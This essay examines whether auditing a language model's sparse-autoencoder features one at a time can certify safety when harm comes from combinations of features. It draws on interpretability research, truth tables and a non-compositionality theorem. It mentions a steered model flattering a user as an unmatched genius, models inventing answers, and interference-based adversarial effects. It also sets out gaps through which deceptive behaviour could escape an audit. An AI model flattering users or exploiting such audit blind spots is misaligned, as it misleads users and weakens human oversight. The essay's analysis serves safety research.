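# Can checking a model's features one by one certify that it is safe when harm comes from combinations?

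## What a feature audit is and the argument that it could certify safety

In a feature audit, auditors split the internal activity of an AI language model into many small pieces called features, describe each one, test what it does, and judge it harmless or suspect. The practice comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks into algorithms that people can follow. Some of the field's leading researchers have hoped that a complete audit might one day not only find faults but also show that a model will never deceive or manipulate anyone. But a harmful output may come from a combination of features that are each harmless on their own.

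### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model's state for a given token is a long list of numbers called an activation vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Most of the network's individual units, called neurons, do not stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The *Interpretability info sheet* from the AI company Anthropic compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mean almost nothing until they are combined.

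Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, that is, in fixed patterns across the whole list of numbers. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words. If one takes the list for "king", subtracts "man" and adds "woman", the result lands near "queen", as though royalty and gender each had a direction of its own. A feature is such a direction, or sometimes a unit, which researchers take to stand for one thing and which can be strongly or weakly active. (Whether features so defined are the right units for everything a model computes is a matter of dispute.)

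A layer with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to need far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks trained on artificial data can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small share of inputs. Many features of language must be very sparse. For example, the paper notes that language models have information about several of its authors, whose names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens. Because the directions overlap, one active feature disturbs the reading of another, which is called interference.

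### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + e

Here each d is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active (never below zero), b is a constant, and e is what the dictionary fails to capture. Training penalizes both the size of e and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty keeps most strengths at zero.

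In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, but about 65 percent were never active on a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The rewritten activations accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals, so the features could leave up to 35 percent unexplained.

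A two-dimensional layer is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it holds three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). According to Elhage and colleagues, this triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features, and their small networks learned it. Suppose also that an SAE has found the three directions and computes each feature's value in the simplest way, by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

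For the activation (2, 0.1), the SAE assigns feature 1 a strength of 2 and the other features a strength of zero. The rewritten activation is 2 × d₁ = (2, 0), and the leftover is (0, 0.1). To ablate feature 1, a researcher removes its contribution, so the later layers receive (0, 0.1), and checks how the output changes. To steer with feature 1, the researcher sets its strength to a chosen value, such as 10, so the later layers receive (10, 0.1).

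Now let more than one feature be active, each at a true strength of 2:

| Active features | Activation | Strengths the SAE reads (1, 2, 3) | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

A feature active on its own is read without error. When two are active together, each is read at half strength, and the rest is in the leftover. When all three are active, they cancel, and the layer is in the same state as when nothing is active, with no leftover to show that something is missing. Squeezing two features into one dimension has a similar result. The network can point them in opposite directions and read either one without error, but, as Elhage and colleagues note, it then cannot represent both at once.

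This works because the combinations are rare. If each of the three features is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then exactly one is active on about 2.9 percent of inputs and exactly two on about 0.03 percent, so errors on pairs have little effect on training. Elhage and colleagues show that as features become sparser, inputs with at most one active feature increasingly dominate the quantity that training minimises. The example exaggerates the overlap between features, since real layers have thousands of dimensions and their feature directions can be almost at right angles. The same researchers also say it is very unclear how much of their toy results carries over to real networks.

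### How auditors describe and test a feature

An SAE produces feature directions without labels. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, or have another language model propose an answer. For a handful of features, Templeton and colleagues then tried to show that the concept is really present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the output as one would expect from its label. To test the first claim, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about a thousand activations of each feature against its label. Strong activations fitted the label well, and weak ones less well. They had more trouble determining whether a feature becomes active every time its concept appears.

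Steering provided the evidence about features' effects. Holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed strength made the model start describing itself as the bridge. Setting an "unsafe code" feature to five times its maximum made it write a short program containing a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can exploit. A later edition of the same work, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), shows the model's output before and after turning up a "sycophantic praise" feature. When a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the model at first answers that the phrase is old and well known, but afterward it calls the user an unmatched genius.

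Ablation instead shows which of the features already active on a prompt the output depends on. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much each feature favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence was instead about the team's biggest rival, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. How strongly a feature was active was a poor guide to its importance. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by strength, and just three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most. The researchers admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, and the results for some other prompts were less clear.

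Much of this work no longer needs people. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent receives a request for a certain kind of feature, such as those that mark harmful content. It retrieves candidates and compares their activity on prompts that match the request and on random prompts. In a safety case study, the agent also steered a model's activations against a direction it had found, and the model refused less often.

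These tests change one feature at a time. A feature is harmless alone if varying only that feature does not produce the harmful behaviour. A few hundred other features are still active on the same token because of the prompt the researcher happened to choose, and the result is relative to that background.

### Finding a problem, adding evidence, certifying an absence

The least demanding use of an audit is to find a problem. One discovery is enough, so it matters little that the dictionary is incomplete or that most features remain unexamined. Templeton and colleagues had dictionaries too large to inspect exhaustively, so they searched with targeted prompts and found features for security flaws, scam emails, secrecy, deception and the development of biological weapons. They warn against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and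 actually lying are different things. A suspicious feature is a reason to investigate when it becomes active and what happens then.

An audit that finds nothing could also serve as evidence in a safety case, alongside tests of the model's behaviour. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the idea to advanced AI. How much the audit should count depends on how likely the auditors were to notice a problem if there was one. That likelihood may be low for a search over part of the features in one layer, but the result would still be some evidence.

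To certify is to establish that a behaviour will not occur in a stated range of conditions, under stated assumptions. A feature audit that finds no problems can therefore certify safety only if its search missed nothing that matters. Current work sometimes uses the word for a statistical guarantee. One specification in *Lumos* (2025), for example, covers three-turn conversations in which each question comes from a fixed set of harm-eliciting questions and resembles the one before it. The tester samples 1,000 such conversations and computes a bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. If the model answered safely in all 1,000, the bound would be about 0.4 percent for conversations sampled this way. That guarantee is definite and useful, but it allows some failures and covers no other conversations. The researchers who hoped to certify models through their features wanted a stronger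 guarantee.

### Where the hope came from

Elhage and colleagues set out the idea in 2022. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they thought a list of all its features would be a promising tool. With a complete list, researchers could make claims about every feature and so move towards saying that certain types of circuit do not exist in the model. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. A complete list might also help against dangers that nobody had thought to look for, since in a sense it would cover everything the network does.

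This is why they saw superposition as a safety problem as well as a scientific puzzle. If every feature had its own neuron, listing the neurons would list the features, but when features are overlapping directions, nobody can read them off that way. Identifying one direction, removing it and searching what remains doesn't work either, because removing one direction also removes part of the others.

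In a side note to the same passage, they add an important qualification. A complete list of features would make it easy to say that a model contains no "deceptive behavior" feature, "but that isn't quite what we want". A model that represents the world will represent unsavoury behaviour too. It could hardly summarise *Othello* or warn a user about a fraudulent email without some representation of deceit. They suggest that a better claim might be that none of the features for deceptive behaviour takes part in circuits X, Y and Z. This claim is about the connections between features, so an auditor would have to know what each feature feeds into as well as what it represents. The auditor would also have to say which circuits are dangerous, which the proposal leaves open.

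Anthropic took up this hope in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), which looks forward to something like a "code review" of models that would either identify unsafe aspects or "provide strong guarantees of safety", and calls the project "a big, risky bet". Two months later, Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* that for safety we want to be able to say that "a model will never lie". Machine learning usually measures average performance over a known range of inputs, but "never" has to hold in the worst case, including on inputs unlike any in training. A complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate over, and so a way to reason about all of a model's behaviour. Olah, who had also worked on the 2022 paper, called this "a vague, highly speculative idea". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since expressed a related hope that looking inside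 models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) systematically, rather than discovering each one by trial, as people do now.

Critics have treated the idea as a strategy in its own right. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a plan to list all the features and check whether each is safe, and traces it to the texts by Elhage and Olah. *Critiques of Interpretability* calls this plan enumerative safety and objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than individual features. Elhage and Olah described, with heavy hedging, what one might build if superposition were solved, and did not claim to have a method of certification.

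### The argument and its four premises

For the plan to end in a certificate, something has to connect the verdicts on single features to a conclusion about the model. Spelled out, the argument is this:

Finding: The audit has judged every feature on its list harmless alone.

Premise 1 (completeness): The list contains every feature the model computes with.

Premise 2 (description): Each feature's label states correctly what the feature does wherever it is active.

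Premise 3 (composition): If every feature is harmless alone, every combination of features that can occur is harmless.

Premise 4 (coverage): What the auditors found on the inputs they tested holds on the inputs they did not test.

Conclusion: The model will not produce the harmful behaviour in the stated range of conditions.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, and an auditor who wants it has to defend each of them.

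The largest of the early audits fell far short of completeness. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their 34-million-feature dictionary. The more often a concept occurred in the training text, the more likely it was to have a feature. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of the full set, and that finding a full set for all layers with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model. This is a concern for an auditor looking for rare and dangerous knowledge, because the dictionary tends to leave out concepts that are rare in the training text.

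The description premise is better supported for strong activations than for weak ones. A feature for transit infrastructure, which responds to trains, ferries and tunnels, was also weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little and note that the largest have the most effect on behaviour. That is reasonable for understanding a feature, but a certificate requires the label to be right wherever the feature is active, and a list of the feature's twenty strongest examples cannot show that.

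The SAEs in that study learned from ordinary text, without images or conversations in the format that the model's users see. Many features still responded to pictures of the things they represented, which is evidence that they generalise beyond their training data. But Elhage and colleagues had argued that a useful statement about safety must rest on accounts that hold for all the inputs a model normally receives, and for unusual ones as well, and that an understanding built on a narrow slice of inputs was unlikely to meet this standard.

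Larger dictionaries, better labels and wider testing would all help with these three premises, but they would not establish the composition premise. Even if the list were complete, every label were exact and every finding held for all inputs, the auditors would still need some reason to think that harmless features stay harmless when combined.

People study features one at a time because searching through their combinations looks hopeless. Twenty features that can each be on or off allow more than a million patterns, and every further feature doubles the number. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to search the space of a model's internal states unless it could be broken into independent components, "each of which we can understand on its own". Olah likewise speaks of features that we can reason about independently. But being able to understand each part separately does not mean that safe parts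 are safe in combination, and neither text says that it does. Bricken and colleagues say that one must also understand how components interact before reasoning about a whole network. Templeton and colleagues write that a truly satisfactory analysis of their safety-relevant features would probably have to include the circuits to which these belong. An audit that certifies a model by checking only its individual features relies on the composition premise, whether or not anyone has defended it.

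Templeton and colleagues give a harmless example of why the premise needs a defence. They point out that a model need not have a feature for New York City if it has one for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, since the two together identify the city. An auditor checking each feature would see two ordinary geographical labels and none for New York City. The same could happen with concepts other than cities. A participant in the online discussion of the essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* raised a similar worry about a much more thorough audit than any yet attempted. Another participant had suggested that understanding 99.9 percent of a model would be enough, because one could run the part one understood and leave out the rest. The first replied that such an understanding would include a very long tail of small rules of thumb,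 and that there was no knowing "what may emerge from combining many things that individually make sense".

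## How harmless parts can make a harmful whole

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of contributions from its features. The activation then passes through the model's later layers, which determine how the features affect the output. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) prove in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that the features' effects on the output would also add up if those layers only scaled and added numbers. But the layers also multiply numbers together and damp or cut off negative ones, so one feature can strengthen, cancel or switch off the effect of another.

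### Additive effects and interactions

Take one prompt and a few of the features active on it, and hold everything else fixed. Write v(S) for the amount of harmful behaviour when the features in the set S are on and the others in the group are off. It could be the probability of a harmful answer. Two features have additive effects if switching on both changes v by the sum of the changes that each makes alone. Their interaction is the amount by which this fails:

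I(1, 2) = v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(neither)

Suppose the chance of a harmful answer is 1 percent with both features off, 2 percent with only feature 1 on, and 3 percent with only feature 2 on. If the effects were additive, the chance would be 4 percent with both on. If it is 30 percent instead, the interaction adds 26 percentage points, and testing each feature alone would not have revealed it.

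With three features, one subtracts the three pairwise interactions as well, and what remains is the interaction of order 3. In general, the interaction of order k is the part of the joint effect of k features that no smaller group accounts for. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives the formula, in which |S| is the number of features in S:

I(S) = the sum, over every set T contained in S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

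Adding up these terms for all the groups inside a set gives exactly the value of v for that set, so together they fully account for what the set does. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) describes the terms as pure effects and pure interactions. The product x₁x₂, which is zero unless both features are on, is a pure interaction of two features. Ten features have 1,024 terms, and only ten of those are effects of single features.

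Interactions between features, like the results of single-feature tests, depend on how the other features are set. Ma and colleagues define the interaction of a pair for one setting of the other features and then average over settings. This average can mislead an auditor, because an interaction that is positive in some settings and negative in others may average to zero.

### Two truth tables

It helps to simplify further and let both the features and the harm be either on or off.

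| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Harm under AND | Harm under exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | no | no |
| on | off | no | yes |
| off | on | no | yes |
| on | on | yes | no |

Suppose two features cause harm only when both are on (a logical AND). An auditor who starts with both off and turns on each one alone will see no harm. The composition premise, that harmless parts make a harmless whole, is therefore not true by logic alone.

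Under exclusive-or, the same auditor finds the harm on the first attempt, because turning on either feature alone causes it. But an auditor who only observes the features one at a time, without intervening, can miss their role. If each feature is on for a random half of the inputs, independently of the other, harm occurs half the time whether feature 1 is on or off, so feature 1 looks irrelevant, and so does feature 2. Observation would have worked under AND, where harm occurs half the time when feature 1 is on and never when it is off.

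Exclusive-or extends to any number of features as parity, where harm occurs when an odd number of them are on. If any k − 1 of the k features are fixed in any pattern, the remaining one decides whether the total is odd or even. That feature is on half the time, so the probability of harm is still one half. An auditor who watched only nine of ten features would learn nothing about the output, however long they watched. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) use the three-feature case to test scores that researchers commonly use to measure how pairs of inputs interact. Some of the scores are zero for every pair. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus a quarter, although no pair has an interaction of its own under these random settings.

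Ma and colleagues measure the share of a behaviour's variation that the best additive formula leaves unexplained. When every feature is on or off at random, that share is 100 percent for exclusive-or. For AND, it is a third with two features and rises to about 99 percent with ten.

Switching on features one at a time therefore misses harm that requires two features together (AND), while checking whether each feature correlates with harm can miss harm that occurs when exactly one of two features is on (exclusive-or). Harm that depends on four features can escape both tests. For example, harm might occur only when features 1 and 2 are on and 3 and 4 are off, or the reverse. If all four start off, switching on any one of them causes no harm. Under random settings, harm occurs one time in eight whether a given feature is on or off.

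Real features are sparse, however, so AND should worry an auditor more than exclusive-or. If two features are each on for 1 percent of inputs, independently, exclusive-or is hard to miss, because harm occurs 99 percent of the time when feature 1 is on and 1 percent of the time when it is off. Under AND, harm occurs on only one input in 10,000, or one in a million with three such features. Ordinary use would rarely show the combination, but someone who wanted to produce it might need only one well-chosen prompt.

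### Four ways a combination turns harmful

In a conjunction, harm occurs only when all the parts are present. A thief can do little with a bank card without its PIN, or with the PIN without the card. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The model will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or for cleaning with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The refusal is correct, and it depends on something in the later layers that responds to the pair. An auditor checking features one by one would find two household products and no danger in either.

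A combination can also disable a safeguard. A pan left on the stove will usually set off a smoke alarm in time, and removing the alarm's battery doesn't start a fire, but the two together can burn a house down. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism behind some of a model's false statements. By default, a question activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. If the question is about somebody famous, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model replies. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because his name was familiar, even though the model did not have the answer. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.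 When they activated them for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model answered with a seemingly random sport.

An auditor would have no reason to object to a "known answer" feature, since the model relies on such features to answer ordinary questions. The harm comes from that feature combined with others that promote a plausible guess. The evidence is limited because Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get these effects, and they think they have found only part of the mechanism.

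Harm can also arise when small contributions add up past a threshold, just as a lift can be overloaded even though each passenger is well under its weight limit. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes how language models recall facts in a similar way. Several separate mechanisms each favour the right answer, none strongly enough alone, and their sum produces it. Harmful answers could arise in the same way. Suppose that three features each add 0.4 to a score, and that a harmful answer appears once the score passes 1. Tests of single features and pairs would find no harm, because two features give only 0.8, but all three together give 1.2 and produce the harmful answer.

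In this example, the features' effects on the score are purely additive. They interact only in whether the harmful answer occurs, which requires all three features together. Additive effects are therefore not enough to make the composition premise true. An auditor can still predict the danger by adding the effects, but only if the audit recorded each 0.4 rather than just the verdict "harmless."

Interference can cause harm even when none of the features producing it is related to that harm. On some cheap keyboards, pressing three keys at once also registers a fourth, because the keys share wires. Features in superposition can interfere in a similar way because they share dimensions. Suppose a hundred features, which could be about anything, each overlap slightly with the direction of a harmful feature, so that each one active at strength 1 changes the harmful feature's reading by 0.05. When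 all hundred are active, the total change is typically about 0.5 if the overlaps are a random mixture of positive and negative. If all the overlaps are positive, the total is 5, and the later layers receive much the same signal as if the harmful feature were strongly active.

Researchers have studied this mainly as an explanation of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports on 30 models trained on data of varying sparsity. Sparser features led to more superposition and more vulnerable models, with one marked dip where features had paired off in opposite directions. The paper proposes the mechanism just described, in which small changes to many features add up to a large change in one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, agrees that interference can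 be small on typical inputs and large on chosen ones, but points out that the formula for such an attack does not prove that superposition causes the vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which covers toy models and image networks, likewise presents superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause. Interference of this kind could plausibly lead a language model to give harmful answers, but there is little direct evidence of this so far.

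### The non-compositionality theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes the AND case. Its parts are capabilities that AI agents hold, such as searching for flights or issuing a reservation. Rules state which capabilities unlock others, and a rule applies only when every capability it requires is present. To find everything an agent can reach, called the closure, one starts with the agent's capabilities, adds whatever the rules unlock, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the paper's worked example, an agent that starts out able to interpret a travel request and look up the customer's profile reaches, in five rounds, all twelve capabilities involved in booking a trip to Paris. Under one of the rules, the agent can compare prices only once it has the profile, the flight search and the hotel search.

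Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains none of them. The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden, and a single rule:

u₁ and u₂ together → f

An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can reach nothing further, because the rule requires both. If two such agents pool their capabilities, the rule fires and they reach the forbidden capability f. No smaller example exists, since any example needs two separate harmless capabilities and a forbidden one.

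Spera stresses that an ordinary graph, with arrows from one capability to another, cannot represent this failure. An arrow from u₁ to f means that u₁ is sufficient for f. Anything that two agents can reach together in such a graph lies at the end of a path that starts with one of them, so that agent could have reached it alone. If both agents are safe in the graph, the pair must be safe too. One could draw separate arrows from u₁ and u₂ to f, which would wrongly mark both as unsafe, or leave the arrows out and miss the danger. One could also add an artificial node meaning "u₁ and u₂ together", but no agent starts with that capability. Spera calls these graphs pairwise, which can be confusing, because they fail when each arrow has a single source, whereas an auditor who tested u₁ and u₂ as a pair would find f immediately.

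Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools, drawn from two public benchmarks, to see how common such rules are. In 42.6 percent of them, at least one step needed several earlier results jointly. The figure was 47.4 percent for one benchmark, where an automated rule identified the dependencies, and 36.5 percent for the other, which came with labels. Repetitions on two further benchmarks were still pending. The tasks were ordinary and nobody measured harm, so the result shows that conjunctive steps are common in tool use, but not that dangerous ones are. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, a follow-up to the theorem, Spera (2026) attributes the same 42.6 percent to sessions in a telecoms deployment with twelve capabilities, a discrepancy that is unexplained.

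### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is correct and mathematically elementary. Spera acknowledges that logicians have long known the underlying fact and that security researchers have studied attackers who gain privileges by combining capabilities. The follow-up paper shows that the framework is equivalent to a simple, well-understood system of if-then rules, in which the theorem takes three lines to prove.

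The counterexample shows that safe parts don't guarantee a safe system, so anyone arguing that a system is safe because its parts are must add something about how the parts connect. But the theorem doesn't establish whether any particular system contains a rule like the one in the counterexample. Spera's claim that "Any system with conjunctive rules will exhibit non-compositional safety" is too strong unless one is free to choose what to forbid. The Paris example has many conjunctive rules, but their results, such as a discounted holiday package, are harmless.

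The same logic applies to features if u₁ and u₂ are two features in a middle layer, f is a harmful answer, and the later layers supply the rule. The composition premise fails in a real model only if some input activates both features together strongly enough, because the premise covers only combinations that can occur. Two features that exclude each other, such as one for French text and one for Korean text on the same token, might never be active together.

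In another respect, the theorem understates the problem. Capabilities in Spera's framework can only add to what an agent reaches, so every set containing an unsafe set is unsafe, and every subset of a safe set is safe. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) contains a similar one-way result for the skills of AI agents, in which a safe combination implies safe skills but not the reverse. Spera proves that parity lies outside the framework, because under parity an extra feature can turn harm back into no harm. By the same reasoning, the framework cannot represent a safeguard, whose presence prevents harm. Language models have such safeguards, including the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a set of active features may be safe as a whole and become unsafe when one of them becomes inactive.

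### Harmless in every context

A defender of feature audits could reply that the definition of "harmless" was too weak. In the AND table, feature 1 passed only because the auditor tested it with feature 2 off. Suppose a feature counts as harmless only if switching it on never turns a harmless state into a harmful one, regardless of which other features are on.

The new definition does make the composition premise provable, if we assume that the model is harmless with all its features off. Any combination can be built from that state by switching on its features one by one. By the definition, harm cannot appear at any step, so the finished combination is harmless.

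Under the new definition, showing that every feature is harmless is equivalent to showing that every combination is harmless, so the auditor can't establish the first without establishing the second. The argument above proves one direction, and the other follows directly from the definition. Under AND, feature 1 fails the stricter test only when feature 2 is on, so the auditor has to test the pair to discover the failure. With 20 on-off features, each feature has 524,288 contexts, and the tests together cover every combination. If feature strength also matters, there are many more contexts to test.

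An auditor might avoid some of this work by learning how the features combine. If the harm involved no interactions among more than two features, testing every feature and every pair would be enough. In a framework like Spera's, where adding to an unsafe set never makes it safe, if the full set passed its test, all its subsets would be safe too. But both conditions concern combinations, so the auditor would have to measure whether they hold in a given model rather than rely on labels for single features.

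Aghilar and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure a component's worst effect, though their work concerns accurate predictions, not safety. For each component, they look for the context in which adding it helps the prediction least. In one experiment, they studied ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in GPT-2, an older language model. Ten heads were few enough for them to test every combination. One head improved the predictions in some contexts but made them worse in its least favourable one. In another experiment, the components were 196 patches of a chest X-ray, which have too many combinations to test, so the researchers tested a sample.

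Testing a component in a sample of contexts can make its worst-case behavior look better than it is, but never worse, apart from measurement error. An auditor who tests a feature on a thousand prompts has tried it in at most a thousand contexts. If the feature does harm in one of them, that result is reliable, but if it does none, the auditor may only have missed the context that matters.

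## Whether harm sits in one feature or in several depends on the units chosen

In the AND example, harm needed two features because the truth table listed them separately. If the table had listed "features 1 and 2 together" as one feature, an auditor checking one feature at a time would have found the harm. Whether something counts as a combination therefore depends on which units are on the auditor's list, and the method that produces the list, usually an SAE, can divide the same model into units in more than one way. The completeness and description premises presuppose that a correct list exists.

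### Coloured shapes

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, illustrates this choice of units with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents circles, triangles and squares, each of which can be red, blue or green. Six features can describe them, three for colour and three for shape, with two active at a time. Nine features also work, one for each coloured shape, with one active at a time. Smith worries that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with too many dictionary entries will memorise the nine combinations even if the model itself uses six features.

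Suppose that only red triangles are harmful. An auditor with the list of six finds nothing wrong with red, which also occurs in harmless red circles, or with triangles, most of which are harmless. The harm is in a combination, so the composition premise is false. An auditor examining the same model with the list of nine finds a single feature labelled "red triangle" and marks it as suspect. The composition premise is now trivially true, since no two features on the list ever occur together.

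SAE training can favour the dictionary of nine because it penalizes the total strength of the active features. Suppose the model gives each colour and each shape its own direction, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, and represents a red triangle by adding the directions for red and triangle. Both dictionaries reproduce this activation exactly. The dictionary of six needs two features at strength 1, for a total of 2. The dictionary of nine needs only one, at a strength of about 1.41, the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of 1.

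### Whether a larger dictionary solves the problem

Even if a larger dictionary can turn a harmful combination into a single named feature, auditors would struggle to give every harmful combination an entry, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Ten attributes that can each take three values produce 30 separate features but 59,049 full combinations. Twenty such attributes produce 60 features and about 3.5 billion combinations.

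The dictionary also learns only from the examples it gets. Suppose that its training data contains every coloured shape except the red triangle, so it has eight entries. The model can still represent a red triangle, by adding red to triangle as before, but the SAE has to rewrite the result with the entries it has:

| Dictionary | Features active for a red triangle | Total strength | Share of squared length left over |
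|---|---|---|---|
| Six colours and shapes | red, triangle | 2 | none |
| All nine coloured shapes | red triangle | 1.41 | none |
| Eight coloured shapes, without the red triangle | red circle, red square, blue triangle, green triangle | 1.89 | one third |

The last row shows the closest match the eight entries allow, with each of the four features at a strength of 0.47. All four have harmless labels, so the auditor again faces a harmful combination of harmless features. The auditor might also overlook what the match leaves unexplained, since dictionaries for real models leave a good deal unexplained anyway. Rare combinations are the most likely to lack an entry, and ordinary testing is also likely to miss them.

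Smith's more basic objection is that a longer catalogue doesn't explain how the model uses what is in it. An SAE could in principle have one entry for every data point, and nobody would learn anything from it. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges character who has a perfect memory but cannot think in abstractions. He gives every whole number its own name and cannot understand the narrator's objection that this is the opposite of a number system. Nine names for coloured shapes similarly hide the fact that the model handles colour and shape separately. An auditor would need to know this to predict the model's response to an untested coloured shape.

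Enlarging the dictionary can still help, because a harmful combination common enough to get its own entry becomes visible to an auditor who could have missed it before. The choice of layer also matters. An auditor of Claude 3.5 Haiku might find one feature for the mixture of bleach and ammonia in later layers, but two separate features in earlier layers.

### Features without a fixed meaning, and knowledge without a feature

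According to the strong feature hypothesis in Smith's title, features account for everything a model computes, and each feature has a single meaning that people can understand. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. Smith thinks there is good evidence for a weaker claim, that models represent many things as directions, but doubts that this accounts for everything a model computes.

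One reason for doubt is that a feature's meaning may be its role in the network, and the texts that activate it may not show that role. For example, a computer program that repeats a step ten times may keep count in a variable. The counter has a definite job, but it doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output, so no collection of inputs would make its meaning clear. Smith sees no reason why a language model shouldn't contain features like this.

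Smith found a related problem when using SAEs to study how small language models handle relative clauses. Several features seemed to register whether a noun was singular or plural, but on the texts that activated them most strongly, many of the same features appeared to do something more specific. An auditor who labelled them from those texts would have missed their grammatical role. A feature that plays different roles in different circuits may not have the single label that the description premise requires.

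Some knowledge may have no feature of its own. Smith borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between explicit representation, where some part of a system stands for the thing it knows, and tacit representation, where the system is disposed to behave in the right way. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because that move led to better positions in a search many moves deep. Some variable presumably records the choice, but the reasons for it may not be stored anywhere. Likewise, many animals behave as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, without representing that goal. If a model's deceptiveness similarly came from many separate habits, a complete list of its features would contain no feature for deception.

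This argument shows what is possible, but language models may not work this way. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside one. Auditors could also look for a variable that records the model's choice, although they would learn from it what the model is about to do and not why. Smith objects to exhaustive guarantees because they require everything that matters to have an explicit feature. Searching for particular worrying features can succeed even if the strong hypothesis is false, and Smith does not object to it.

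Even something that a model represents explicitly may need more than one direction. A model might store the day of the week as a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE could cover that circle with seven features, one per day, or with some other number, and no single feature would show that the model represents the days as a cycle. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists non-linear representations, and compositions that have no features of their own, among the reasons a neuron may respond to unrelated things even without superposition.

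### How well SAE features match the features a model uses

The bias towards fewer active features can leave a feature inactive even when its concept is present. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for dogs and another for greyhounds. When a text mentions a greyhound, both should be active, but the SAE can use fewer features by building "dog" into the direction for greyhounds and leaving the general entry at zero. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) summarises work in which Chanin and colleagues found this pattern, called feature absorption, in SAEs for language models. Features that seemed to have one clear meaning stayed inactive on inputs where their concept was plainly present, because more specific features already included that concept. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not solve the problem. An auditor who tests the "dog" feature together with other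 features will therefore miss some texts that mention dogs.

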